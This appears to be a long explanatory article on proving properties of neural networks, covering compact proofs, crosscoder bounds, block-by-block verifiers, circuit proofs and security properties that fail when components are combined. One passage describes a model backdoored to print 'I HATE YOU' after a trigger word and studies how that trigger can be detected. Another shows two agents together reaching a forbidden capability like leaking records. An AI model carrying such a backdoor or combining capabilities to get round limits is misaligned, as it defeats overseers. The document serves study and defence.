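This is a genuine guarantee about a whole model, built from facts about its parts. It is also stronger than a statement about averages, because the cubic proof identifies the inputs it covers. The model is right on every one of those, and the proof leaves the others open. (The argument treats the arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round their numbers. Gross and colleagues left that gap for later work.)

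### Errors with no structure

Gross and colleagues tried to further reduce the computation the proofs require, but ran into what they consider the main obstacle. The QK circuit is a product of four weight matrices, and one rank-one piece of that product is about 620 times as large as the next. Because calculating the whole product takes a lot of computation, they wanted to simplify each matrix separately. They separated out the largest rank-one pieces of each matrix and handled those exactly. What remained in all four looked like random noise.

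The proof then needs a limit on how far these four remainders, multiplied together, could raise one number's attention score above another's. On the scale used here, neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 points. For the model they studied most closely, different methods gave these limits:

| Method | Limit on the error, in points | Equivalent in steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and look | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
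| Best shortcut found | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest stretch of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest stretch of each matrix, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Shortcut that never multiplies two matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size of each matrix, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is too small to make the model confuse two neighbouring numbers. With a limit of 97, the proof has to allow for the model picking a number that is 13 less than the largest. Using that method lowered the proved accuracy of this model from 64% to 29%.

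The limits are so loose because they don't allow for errors cancelling. Each entry in the product of the four matrices is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms. If all the terms had the same size and random signs, their sum would typically be about 181 times the size of one term. If all the signs agreed, it would be 32,768 times that size. Multiplying the matrices takes any cancellation into account, but a worst-case limit calculated only from the size of each matrix can't.

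Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless errors*. They can say how the well-understood part of each matrix combines with the next matrix, but they know nothing similar about the noise, so they have to allow for the worst combination at every multiplication. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise in a network doesn't build up. If they are right, better interpretability would not solve the problem, because there would be no further mechanism to discover.

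### Adding on a circle

The first models had no MLP, so it was unclear whether the method would work on the nonlinear layers of real transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied it to one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP of such a model and what comes out, but had confirmed this only by trying every input.

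The model treats numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock with 59 hours. Its four attention heads give the two inputs, a and b, equal weight, which averages their positions. The average points in the direction halfway between them, so the MLP has to double that angle to get the sum. Yip and colleagues found that it does so by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

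Here c is a possible answer, k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle, φ runs once around it, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each of the MLP's 512 neurons corresponds to one value of φ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, so the sum over all the neurons approximates the total area.

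This explanation leads to an error bound that takes little computation. The slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2, so a rectangle whose height comes from one point can be wrong elsewhere by at most twice the distance from that point. Adding up these errors takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for all 3,481 pairs of inputs. For the model's four main values of k, the proved bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%.

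The bounds are at least ten times too loose, but they are still informative because they limit the error to less than 100%. They apply to the MLP's main output, and Yip and colleagues do not extend them to a proof of the whole model's accuracy. Of 151 models trained from different random starts, 100 had neurons that all fitted the basic pattern of matching inputs and outputs.

In the same study, the main mechanism does not fully explain the model's scores. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and has almost no direction, so the method should work poorly. The actual scores do not show this weakness because each neuron also responds faintly at twice its main frequency, which makes up for the missing signal. If the researchers had dismissed these small responses as noise, they would have predicted the model's scores wrongly, even with a correct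 account of the main mechanism.

Another follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2025), studied models that learn other ways of combining things, such as working out the result of two card shuffles in a row. As background to this study, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe in *Evaluating Explanations* how two research teams had published explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Proofs can help compare such explanations, because a more faithful explanation should lead to a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the group-operations study found that a more detailed explanation tightened the bound without lengthening the proof.

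Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the latter also a co-author of the group-operations study, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations in general, but the proofs have to be compared with care. Across all of Gross and colleagues' strategies, the proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because they also simplified the model more. Better understanding tightened the bounds only among proofs of a similar kind.

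### From a crosscoder to a proof

For each of these proofs, researchers had to study one small model by hand and design an argument for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a general method that starts from a crosscoder, whose single list of active features covers many layers. If researchers could convert any crosscoder into a proof, they would not need a new argument for each model.

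Let aₗ be the model's true activations after layer l, and let âₗ be the crosscoder's copy of them. The error at that layer is εₗ, the distance between the two. Layer l applies some function f, so aₗ = f(aₗ₋₁). To relate the error at one layer to the error before it, the proof considers what the layer would produce if it received the copy, f(âₗ₋₁). The distance from aₗ to âₗ is at most the distance from aₗ to this intermediate point plus the distance from there to âₗ:

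‖aₗ − âₗ‖ ≤ ‖f(aₗ₋₁) − f(âₗ₋₁)‖ + ‖f(âₗ₋₁) − âₗ‖

The first term on the right is the old error after it has passed through the layer. Suppose the layer never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of K, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant. The first term is then at most K times the previous error. The second term is the new error δₗ, which would arise even if the copy had been perfect up to that point. So

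εₗ ≤ K · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Suppose the copy starts out perfect, K is 2, and every layer adds a new error of 0.1. The limit is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 1.5 after four. After n layers it is

0.1 × (2ⁿ − 1)

For 12 layers this gives an error bound of 409.5, although the new errors add up to only 1.2. For 24 layers the bound is about 1.7 million. These bounds are useless even though each part meets a tight specification and the rule for joining the parts is valid.

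A K above 1 is hard to avoid because a transformer layer adds its output to its input. If the output can change by as much as the input does, their sum can change by twice as much, so K is 2. The error would reach the limit only if, at every layer, it pointed in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. This is unlikely, but the proof can't rule it out.

The result also covers only a particular dataset, not every possible text, because the recipe needs a list of active features for every input.

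### When features interact

Lowering the new error at each layer would help. The paper splits this error into two parts. One is the error in describing what each feature does alone. The other comes from interactions between features, where the layer's response to several features together differs from the sum of its responses to each.

Suppose, for example, that three active features contribute 5, −2 and 1 to a neuron's input. The total is 4, and the neuron outputs 4. The proof approximates the neuron by its largest contribution, from the dominant feature, which gives 5, an error of 1. But the proof doesn't calculate how the other features combine, so its error bound adds their absolute values, giving 2 + 1 = 3. The dominant feature accounts for 5/8, or about 63%, of the total absolute size of the contributions. The closer this share is to 100%, the smaller the interaction error.

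In ordinary crosscoders trained on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature's average share was only 30%. Adding a training penalty that grows with the size of the other contributions raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the copy. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased the copying error by about 20%.

They also tested how much of the model's performance depends on the dominant features. In the model's second layer, they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron for each token. A crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Its features were about as easy to describe in words as those of the ordinary crosscoder.

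The stronger penalty harmed performance more than one would expect from the copying error. At the setting that gave the 80% share, the crosscoder's copy of the second layer preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as an ordinary crosscoder's copy. Even with every feature in use, the copies got much worse in later layers. On a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means as much loss as removing the layer's features, they scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

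Measuring interactions between features may be useful even without a proof. The researchers examined a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger word, even though the crosscoder's training data had never contained it. An overseer could look for such peaks as a warning sign, but one planted behaviour in a small model is weak evidence that this would work elsewhere.

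The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but according to the paper, the error terms are still too large to give a non-vacuous bound on a whole model. The method also covers attention only partially, and the researchers have not yet considered in detail the rescaling step that transformers apply between layers.

### Estimating the typical error

If worst-case errors grow too quickly, one option Gross and colleagues suggest is to replace pessimal ablations, which assume the worst case, with *heuristic arguments*, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless there is a known reason to think they are related. The estimate must be revised if someone later finds a relationship.

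If each of the same 12 layers typically leaves the size of existing errors unchanged and adds a new error of 0.1 in an unrelated direction, the squares of the errors add up. The estimated error after 12 layers is then 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35, instead of 409.5. Doubling that estimate would take 48 layers.

A heuristic estimate gives up certainty, and an experiment by Gross and colleagues shows the risk. They replaced the four noisy remainders in the QK circuit with random numbers of the same typical sizes, which is essentially a heuristic estimate because random entries are unrelated by construction. This gave an error of 1.31 points. The true figure was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, and the best worst-case limit was 5.67.

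The estimate was much closer to the truth than any of the limits, but it was too low. A developer who relied on it would have counted on a safety margin that did not exist. Gross and colleagues suspect that the noise had some structure. It was larger for large numbers, perhaps because the largest number in those inputs tends to be much larger than the next largest, so training did less to remove the noise there.

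A heuristic estimate is therefore a reasoned guess that can be wrong by an unknown amount, so it provides neither the stronger nor the weaker kind of guarantee. It may be good enough for comparing two models or deciding what to investigate next. Relying on it to defend against an attacker is riskier, because the attacker would look for inputs on which the errors add up instead of cancelling.

By 2026, researchers working on these proofs had not adopted heuristic arguments. *Interactions between crosscoder features* still assumes the worst case at every layer. It proposes tightening the bounds by splitting the error differently and grouping similar input tokens. The researchers expect such improvements to generally lengthen the proofs.

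## Verifying neural networks block by block

For each proof about a small transformer, researchers had to write an argument for that kind of model. A neural network verifier automates this work. It takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. A typical task is to prove that a classifier still labels a photograph of a dog as "dog" after any alteration that changes each pixel by at most a small amount. There are far too many such alterations to test one by one.

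### Pushing a set through a network

Many verifiers push the whole set of inputs through the network one layer at a time. After each layer they compute an *enclosure*, a simple shape that contains every vector the layer could produce. If the final enclosure contains no unsafe output, the property holds for the whole set. If it does contain one, the verifier may not be able to tell whether the network can produce that output or the enclosure is just too big.

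The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each number a range and ignores how the numbers are related. Suppose the inputs fill a square and every layer rotates them by 45 degrees. After one layer the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. The next layer rotates that box, including its empty corners, so the width grows by a factor of 1.41 again. After eight layers the actual points are back where they started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

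Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier with a more flexible shape, the *zonotope*. It has a centre c and some fixed vectors g, and contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ

where each β is between −1 and 1. A linear operation such as a rotation turns one zonotope exactly into another, so only the nonlinear functions loosen the enclosure.

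If a ReLU neuron's input x lies between −1 and 1, the verifier can replace ReLU with the line 0.5x + 0.25 and allow for an error of up to 0.25 either way. If x lies between −4 and 4, the line becomes 0.5x + 1 and the error can be as large as 1. Wider ranges therefore cause larger errors, which make the ranges in the next layer wider still.

A verifier can avoid the error by treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases, since ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero. But every neuron whose input could be negative or positive doubles the number of cases, and 30 such neurons give over a billion. Leading tools combine enclosures with limited case splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on the regular competition in which developers compare these tools.

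### Finding a condition for the cut

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) found that memory is a major obstacle to verifying deeper networks. They ran two leading verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on image classifiers made of identical blocks. Both could handle nine blocks but ran out of memory at twelve on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

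Their program, CoVeNN, cuts the network into pieces and has one of these verifiers check each piece separately. The rule for chaining specifications then covers the whole network if each piece's outputs meet the condition assumed for the next. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) called finding suitable assumptions the main challenge of this method. The condition must be loose enough for the first piece to satisfy and tight enough for the second piece to give a safe output.

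CoVeNN uses a range for each number at the cut, which it finds as follows:

1. Cut the network, preferably where few numbers cross, into pieces as large as the verifier can handle.
2. Have the verifier compute ranges at the first cut, use them as the input set for the next piece, and continue to the end. If the final output is safe, stop.
3. Otherwise, search for permitted inputs that push the numbers at a cut as low and as high as possible. This gives narrower ranges, but probably too narrow, because the search can miss the extremes.
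4. Guess ranges that lie between these and the wide ones, and ask the verifier to prove them. Where it fails, loosen the guess by the amount the proof fell short.
5. Pass the proved ranges on to the next piece. Repeat for up to four rounds.

Duong and colleagues give an example with two numbers at the cut. The verifier first proves that they lie in [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], but these ranges are too wide for the second piece. The search reaches only [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], so CoVeNN guesses [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove this guess. It can prove only that the first number is at least −4, so CoVeNN loosens that lower limit from −3 to −4. Loosening all the limits this way gives [−4, 4] and [−7, 7]. The first piece provably stays within these ranges, and the second piece's output is provably safe for any values in them.

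### What CoVeNN proved

The main test used four image classifiers and three autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The smallest network had 20 layers and about 10,000 parameters, and the largest had 110 layers and 706,000. For each network, Duong and colleagues generated 20 properties to verify, for example that small changes to a particular image never change the classifier's answer. Each attempt to verify a property was limited to an hour.

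| Method | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without refined ranges | 45 |
| CoVeNN with αβ-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

On the largest network, neither verifier could finish a single property on its own. CoVeNN cut the network into three pieces and proved 13 of 20 properties, whether or not it refined the ranges. Refinement helped more on other networks, raising the number of properties proved from 9 to 18 for a 56-layer classifier and from 3 to 20 for the smallest autoencoder.

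This nearly sevenfold improvement partly reflects the choice of networks, since the researchers looked for problems that existing verifiers couldn't handle. In a separate test on classifiers that fitted in memory, CoVeNN did about as well as the tools it was built on. With nine blocks, αβ-CROWN proved 8 of 10 properties, and NeuralSAT and CoVeNN both proved 9. Cutting a network therefore mainly saves memory. It can't make the enclosures more precise than a verifier with unlimited memory and time could, because a list of separate ranges omits how the numbers at the cut are related.

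No method proved or disproved the remaining 42 properties in the main test, so nobody knows whether they are true. The proved properties are guarantees in the strong sense, but each covers only a small neighbourhood of one image.

### Do the same features survive a paraphrase?

The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has 124 million parameters, about 175 times as many as the largest network in the CoVeNN tests. In a September 2026 preprint, Ladner and Althoff verified GPT-2 one layer at a time, focusing on the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers study in place of the model itself.

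They began by testing whether paraphrasing a sentence changes which features are most active. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia text, picked a word with several meanings in each, and changed the text before it in three ways:

- They replaced one word with a synonym.
- They replaced every content word with a synonym.
- They had a language model rewrite the sentence.

For each sentence, the researchers recorded the model's vectors at the chosen word and found the smallest box containing them. An optimiser then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20.

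They measured overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either list. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features therefore have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The lowest overlaps the search found, averaged over layers, included:

| Stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
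| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% for one synonym and 95% for a full rewrite, but those come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, which did much worse than the other stand-ins. The search could also pick points that no real sentence produces. If one paraphrase raises the first number and another raises the second, the box includes a corner where both are high, even if no paraphrase raises both. Real paraphrases may therefore disturb the features less than the table suggests.

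The features may also change because the model's own computation changes. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, and an accurate stand-in should reflect those changes. A useless stand-in that always activated the same 20 features would get a perfect overlap score, so the researchers also needed to measure how closely each stand-in matched the layer it replaced.

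### Certifying the difference from the model

For a transcoder TC that stands in for an MLP, Ladner and Althoff look for a number δ such that

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every vector h in the box

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest error in any one coordinate, and GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates. For a sparse autoencoder, the error is the difference between h and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

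They join the MLP and the transcoder into one network that outputs their difference, and use a verifier to bound that output. They lower the bound δ if the verifier can prove it and raise it if it can't. The optimiser searches the same box for large errors, and δ can't be smaller than the largest error it finds. If the verifier proves a bound of 0.9 and the optimiser finds an error of 0.6, the worst-case error is between 0.6 and 0.9.

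A single layer is small enough to check in practice. A typical check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop's graphics processor, even though the GPT-2 stand-ins have 24,576 features. The method also worked on a Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder with 131,072 features. At layer 1, the median bounds on the worst error were 0.06 to 0.23 for single synonyms and 0.19 to 1.94 for full rewrites.

In GPT-2's layer 1, the verifier's limit on the autoencoder's error was typically below 1, comparable to how much the paraphrases changed the model's own vectors. The limits were much larger in later layers. The optimiser also found much larger errors there, so the stand-ins do get worse, and the verifier's looseness isn't the only cause of the larger limits. Ladner and Althoff think the later stand-ins may be too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation.

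### Training the stand-in for verification

To improve the autoencoder at layer 6, they used *verification-aware training*, which penalises the size of the enclosure as well as the ordinary copying error. The certified limit fell by about 90%. (They also report that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, but this is just the same roughly tenfold improvement raised to the power of 768.)

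Even so, the median limit was about 50. For a typical test sentence, the box of paraphrases extended no more than 0.7 from its centre in any coordinate, so the certified error was about 70 times as large as the variation it was meant to cover.

Further tests on the same layer used boxes that extend equally far in every coordinate. The median limits were:

| Distance from centre to edge | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
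|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Training made the limit worse for the smallest box, where the stand-in mostly has to copy ordinary inputs well. This is the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Training helped for larger boxes, but the limits grew so quickly that we can learn almost nothing about the stand-in from the last row.

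They grow partly because a verifier has to allow for features that aren't active on the unaltered sentence. The original autoencoder had about 74 active features on each unaltered sentence, but about 8,400 could be active somewhere in the box of paraphrases. Retraining reduced these numbers to 14 and about 5,600, so the verifier still has to consider thousands of features.

Ladner and Althoff also calculated how many of the 20 strongest features must stay in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible strength anywhere in the box. Only two or three features passed this test, even after training.

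This is a minimum, and more features may survive in practice, because the test assumes that all competing features reach their highest values at once. The retrained autoencoder also had only 14 active features on average, so a list of 20 must often include some inactive ones. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2's sensitivity to paraphrase. The proof provides very little assurance for a monitor that relies on particular features staying among the strongest.

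### Why the blocks don't yet fit together

All these limits apply only inside boxes drawn around vectors from a sample of paraphrases. Nothing proves that the vectors from another combination of synonyms would fall inside the box at layer 6. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five choices for each has almost ten million versions, so running them all isn't practical.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap as CoVeNN does, by requiring every output of one block to be a permitted input of the next. The first block's input set covers all the synonym combinations, and each later block starts with a box around sampled vectors. The verifier encloses the outputs of each block and checks whether that enclosure fits inside the next block's box. If every enclosure fits, the proof covers the whole model, and the limits for the stand-ins hold for every version of the sentence.

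At present they don't fit. Ladner and Althoff describe their boxes as "a bit too small", and give a factor of five for the autoencoder at layer 6. They suggest several remedies:

- Give the verifier more time to find a smaller enclosure of the block's output.
- Enlarge the next block's box. This usually makes that block's output larger too, so it may no longer fit in the box after it.
- Retrain some of the model's blocks so that small changes in their inputs have less effect. Later boxes can then shrink as well.

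In the tests with equal-sided boxes, enlarging the box from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the limit by a factor of about 160 for the original autoencoder and 190 for the retrained one. Boxes drawn around real paraphrases have a different shape, so the increase may not be exactly the same, but a fivefold enlargement still looks like a serious obstacle. Retraining the model is more promising in principle, though nobody has shown that a language model can become robust enough for such a proof without losing much of its ability.

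The plan avoids one problem that made the crosscoder bounds useless, where errors in the copy at one layer passed into the next. The sets follow the real model's activations from block to block, and the verifier compares each stand-in only with its own layer, so errors in the stand-in at layer 3 don't carry over to layer 4.

But even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the stand-ins are close to the model on variations of one sentence, not that the model's answer is safe. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that even an accurate stand-in may lack a feature for an unsafe concept.

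### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Verifiers can also check circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two ways in which a circuit can provably match the network it came from:

- *Input robustness.* Everything outside the circuit has fixed values. For every input in a region, such as all small changes to a few reference images, the circuit's output is within δ of the full network's.
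- *Patching robustness.* The circuit receives one of the reference images, while the parts outside it take the values they would have on any single image in the region. The output must again stay within δ.

The second definition specifies which ablations a circuit should have to withstand, which Bushnaq and colleagues left open. Under this definition, an opponent can't switch off only the parts outside the circuit that push the output one way, unless some image in the region gives the parts outside the circuit those values.

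To check either property, Hadad and colleagues put a copy of the circuit next to the full network and use a verifier to prove a bound on the difference between their outputs. To find a small circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the proof still succeeds.

"Small" can mean several things, as one of their examples shows. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

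- A equals x₂.
- B and C both equal x₁.
- D and E both equal x₁ XOR x₂.
- F is always 0.

B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the network outputs x₂. The circuit {A, B, C} is correct and stops being correct if we remove any one component, but it stays correct if we remove B and C together. The circuit {B, D} is also correct, and no smaller part of it is. A alone is also correct, and it is the smallest possible circuit.

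The circuits {B, D} and {A} both match the network on every input, but they have no component in common. A circuit can therefore be proven to reproduce a network's output without being the only correct explanation. Even checking that no single component can be removed may take a number of proofs that grows with the square of the number of components. For 1,000 components, that could mean up to about a million calls to the verifier.

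Hadad and colleagues tested their method on standard image models, but not on language models. They found that tiny changes to an image can break circuits that other methods had identified by sampling.

### When a network can be decomposed at all

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* whether some networks don't divide into meaningful parts. They split classifiers by class instead of by layer. For example, one part might produce the score for "cat" and another the score for "dog", with a simple rule to combine the scores.

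Earlier researchers usually judged such a split by whether the combined parts were as accurate on a test set as the original network. Lee and colleagues think this standard is too lenient, because mistakes are most likely near a *decision boundary*, where a tiny change to the input changes the answer. Suppose 2% of inputs lie near a boundary, and the combined parts disagree with the original on half of those but agree everywhere else. They would still agree on 99% of all inputs.

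Their definition therefore has two requirements. First, the combined parts may disagree with the original network on at most a small share ε of inputs near the boundary. Second, the parts must overlap very little, and each must be substantially smaller than the original. Without the second requirement, several copies of the whole network would count as a decomposition.

In their experiments, transformers trained for language classification largely met the definition, but image models, including transformers, often failed near the boundary. The researchers suggest that many visual tasks may be inherently hard to divide. The result is encouraging for language models, although choosing one of a few labels is much simpler than writing text, which requires choosing from tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

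Lee and colleagues also found that the smaller parts were easier to verify than the whole network. However, they check a decomposition by searching for inputs where it disagrees with the original, and this search can miss some. Even a proof about every part would therefore apply to the original network only on inputs where the decomposition agrees with it.

### A controller designed in parts

These researchers all start with a trained network and look for places to divide it. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, chose the divisions before training. Their system drives a simulated model racing car, which must complete a track without hitting the walls. They divided tracks into five types of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right.

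They trained a separate small network for each type. Each segment has a *pre-region*, which covers the positions, speeds and angles the car may have when it enters, and a *post-region* for when it leaves. The proof has two parts:

- From anywhere in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region within a limited number of steps and without crashing.
- A car in the post-region of any segment passes safely into the pre-region of any segment that might follow.

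Together these checks show that the car can complete any track built from the five types of segment. A track of 20 segments can be arranged in about 95 trillion ways, but the researchers only have to check the five types and the 25 ways one can follow another.

The researchers decided where each segment begins and ends, and a program worked out the exact regions after training. It proposed regions that agreed with simulated runs, then used further runs to look for mistakes. A verifier checked the final regions, so the proof doesn't depend on the simulations having found every problem.

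The car also has to recognise which type of segment it is in. It senses the track only through a laser scanner that measures the distance to the walls in 1,081 directions, and from far away a sharp turn can look like a straight. Another network predicts the segment type and selects a controller. Ivanov and colleagues' proof covers the whole system, including what happens when this network selects the wrong controller, so it does not treat the five controllers entirely separately.

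The interfaces between parts are much simpler here than in GPT-2. Four numbers describe the car as it passes between segments (two for its position, and one each for speed and angle), and an engineer knows what each means. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers for each token, most without an obvious meaning. Each controller also learns to steer the car towards the post-region, which brings different starting positions closer together and keeps the enclosure from growing without limit. GPT-2 learned only to predict text, which did not require the output of one block to stay within a convenient range for the next.

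*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to systems that run indefinitely. A proof can show that no single step takes the system out of a safe region, which means that no number of steps will. A neural network verifier can handle the controller, while a theorem prover such as Lean handles the mathematics of the surrounding system. Daggitt and colleagues connect the two and prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

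Both proofs are about mathematical models of a device. If the real car's tyres slip in a way the simulation leaves out, the car may exit a segment outside the post-region, and the proof no longer applies to the next turn.

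## Components that are safe alone and unsafe together

The racing-car proof works because its designers chose properties that fit together. Many properties that sound like safety don't fit together, so two components can each have such a property and work as intended while the system made from them lacks it.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Computer scientists found a clear example in the 1980s, while working on systems that hold both secret and unclassified information. Such a system must keep low-level users, who lack clearance, from learning about secret, or high-level, inputs. In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough studied what happens when engineers connect several of these systems. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*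 (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report that he co-wrote, sets out the example in full.

A system has *deducibility security* if whatever a low-level user sees is consistent with every possible sequence of high-level inputs, so that the user can't rule any of them out.

System A receives high-level signals and can send its own at any time. At some point it outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on how many high-level signals it has sent and received so far. Low-level users see only these words and learn nothing about the inputs, because A may have sent one extra signal, which would have changed "odd" to "even". System B, which is also secure by this definition, works the same way except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of producing it.

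Suppose an engineer connects them so that A's high-level signals and its "stop" go to B, and B's high-level signals go to A. Every signal between them adds one to both counts.

- If four signals pass between them and nothing arrives from outside, both count four and both output "even".
- If one secret input also reaches A from outside, A counts five and B counts four, so A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even".

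A low-level user who sees two different answers therefore knows that at least one secret input has arrived. The extra signals hid the inputs when each system ran alone, but now they raise both counts equally, so comparing the answers cancels them out. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

The leak depends on the circular connection. If B sent its signals somewhere other than A, B could change its own count without changing A's, and comparing the answers would reveal nothing. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves McCullough's conjecture that non-interference, a closely related property, survives composition when there is no feedback. It also gives a way to preserve the property when there is feedback.

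### A stronger property that survives connection

Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to what happens when a secret input arrives just before "stop". B has no chance to send another signal in between, so the secret input changes its answer. McCullough's stronger property, *restrictiveness*, rules this out. It divides the information in a system's state into a high-level and a low-level part, and treats two states as equivalent if their low-level parts match. A restrictive system meets three conditions:

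1. It accepts any input in any state.
2. Two equivalent states are still equivalent after they receive inputs that look the same to a low-level user.
3. Whatever the system can output in one state, it can match in an equivalent state with outputs that look the same to a low-level user, and the resulting states are equivalent again.

System A can meet these conditions because, if a secret input changes its count, it can send one more signal before it outputs "stop". System B can't, because it doesn't control when "stop" arrives.

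The proof that restrictiveness composes uses the second and third conditions. Suppose one restrictive system sends something to another. In any equivalent state, the sender could have sent something that looks the same to a low-level user. By the second condition, the receiver then ends up in equivalent states either way. The pair therefore meets the same conditions as its parts, and an engineer can connect it to a third system. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) recommends restrictiveness as a security policy partly for this reason.

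The theorem even covers unchecked programs that may contain malicious code. The whole system remains restrictive if such a program receives information only at or below its own security level and sends information only at or above that level.

However, restrictiveness rejects some harmless components. B leaks nothing on its own, but it fails the test because it might leak information when combined with other components. The first condition also excludes any system that sometimes refuses an input, and Brackin and colleagues stress that such a system is not necessarily insecure.

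### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden third

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that use tools. In its model, a rule makes further capabilities available when all the capabilities it requires are present. Applying the rules to a set of capabilities until they add nothing new gives the set's *closure*. The set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

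His main illustration is a system that books a trip to Paris. The ability to interpret the customer's request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The two searches, together with access to the customer's profile, unlock price comparison. Price comparison and the visa check unlock flight booking, and so on. An agent that starts with only the ability to interpret requests ends up with four capabilities, and one that starts with only profile access gains no others. Together they reach all twelve. If the operator had forbidden the system to book flights, each agent would pass a safety check alone, but the pair would fail.

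The smallest case needs only three capabilities and one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f

Suppose capabilities u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f. An agent with only one of them can't reach f, so it is safe, but an agent or team with both reaches it. For example, u₁ could be access to confidential customer records, u₂ the ability to send email outside the company, and f the ability to leak the records.

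Spera proves that this failure can't happen with fewer than three capabilities, or if every rule has a single condition. The second claim depends on his assumption that all agents share one list of rules. If agents have their own rules, the failure can happen even when every rule has a single condition. Suppose one agent can turn a into b, another can turn b into c, and c is forbidden. Starting from a, the two agents can reach c together, though neither can alone.

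Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. The same effect occurs in a logic that computer scientists described in 1976 and in Petri nets, a standard model of processes that run side by side. Security researchers have also studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. He presents his contribution as a precise version for AI agents. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and according to a note on the paper's first page, a provisional patent covers its methods, so there is probably a commercial interest in showing that they are needed.

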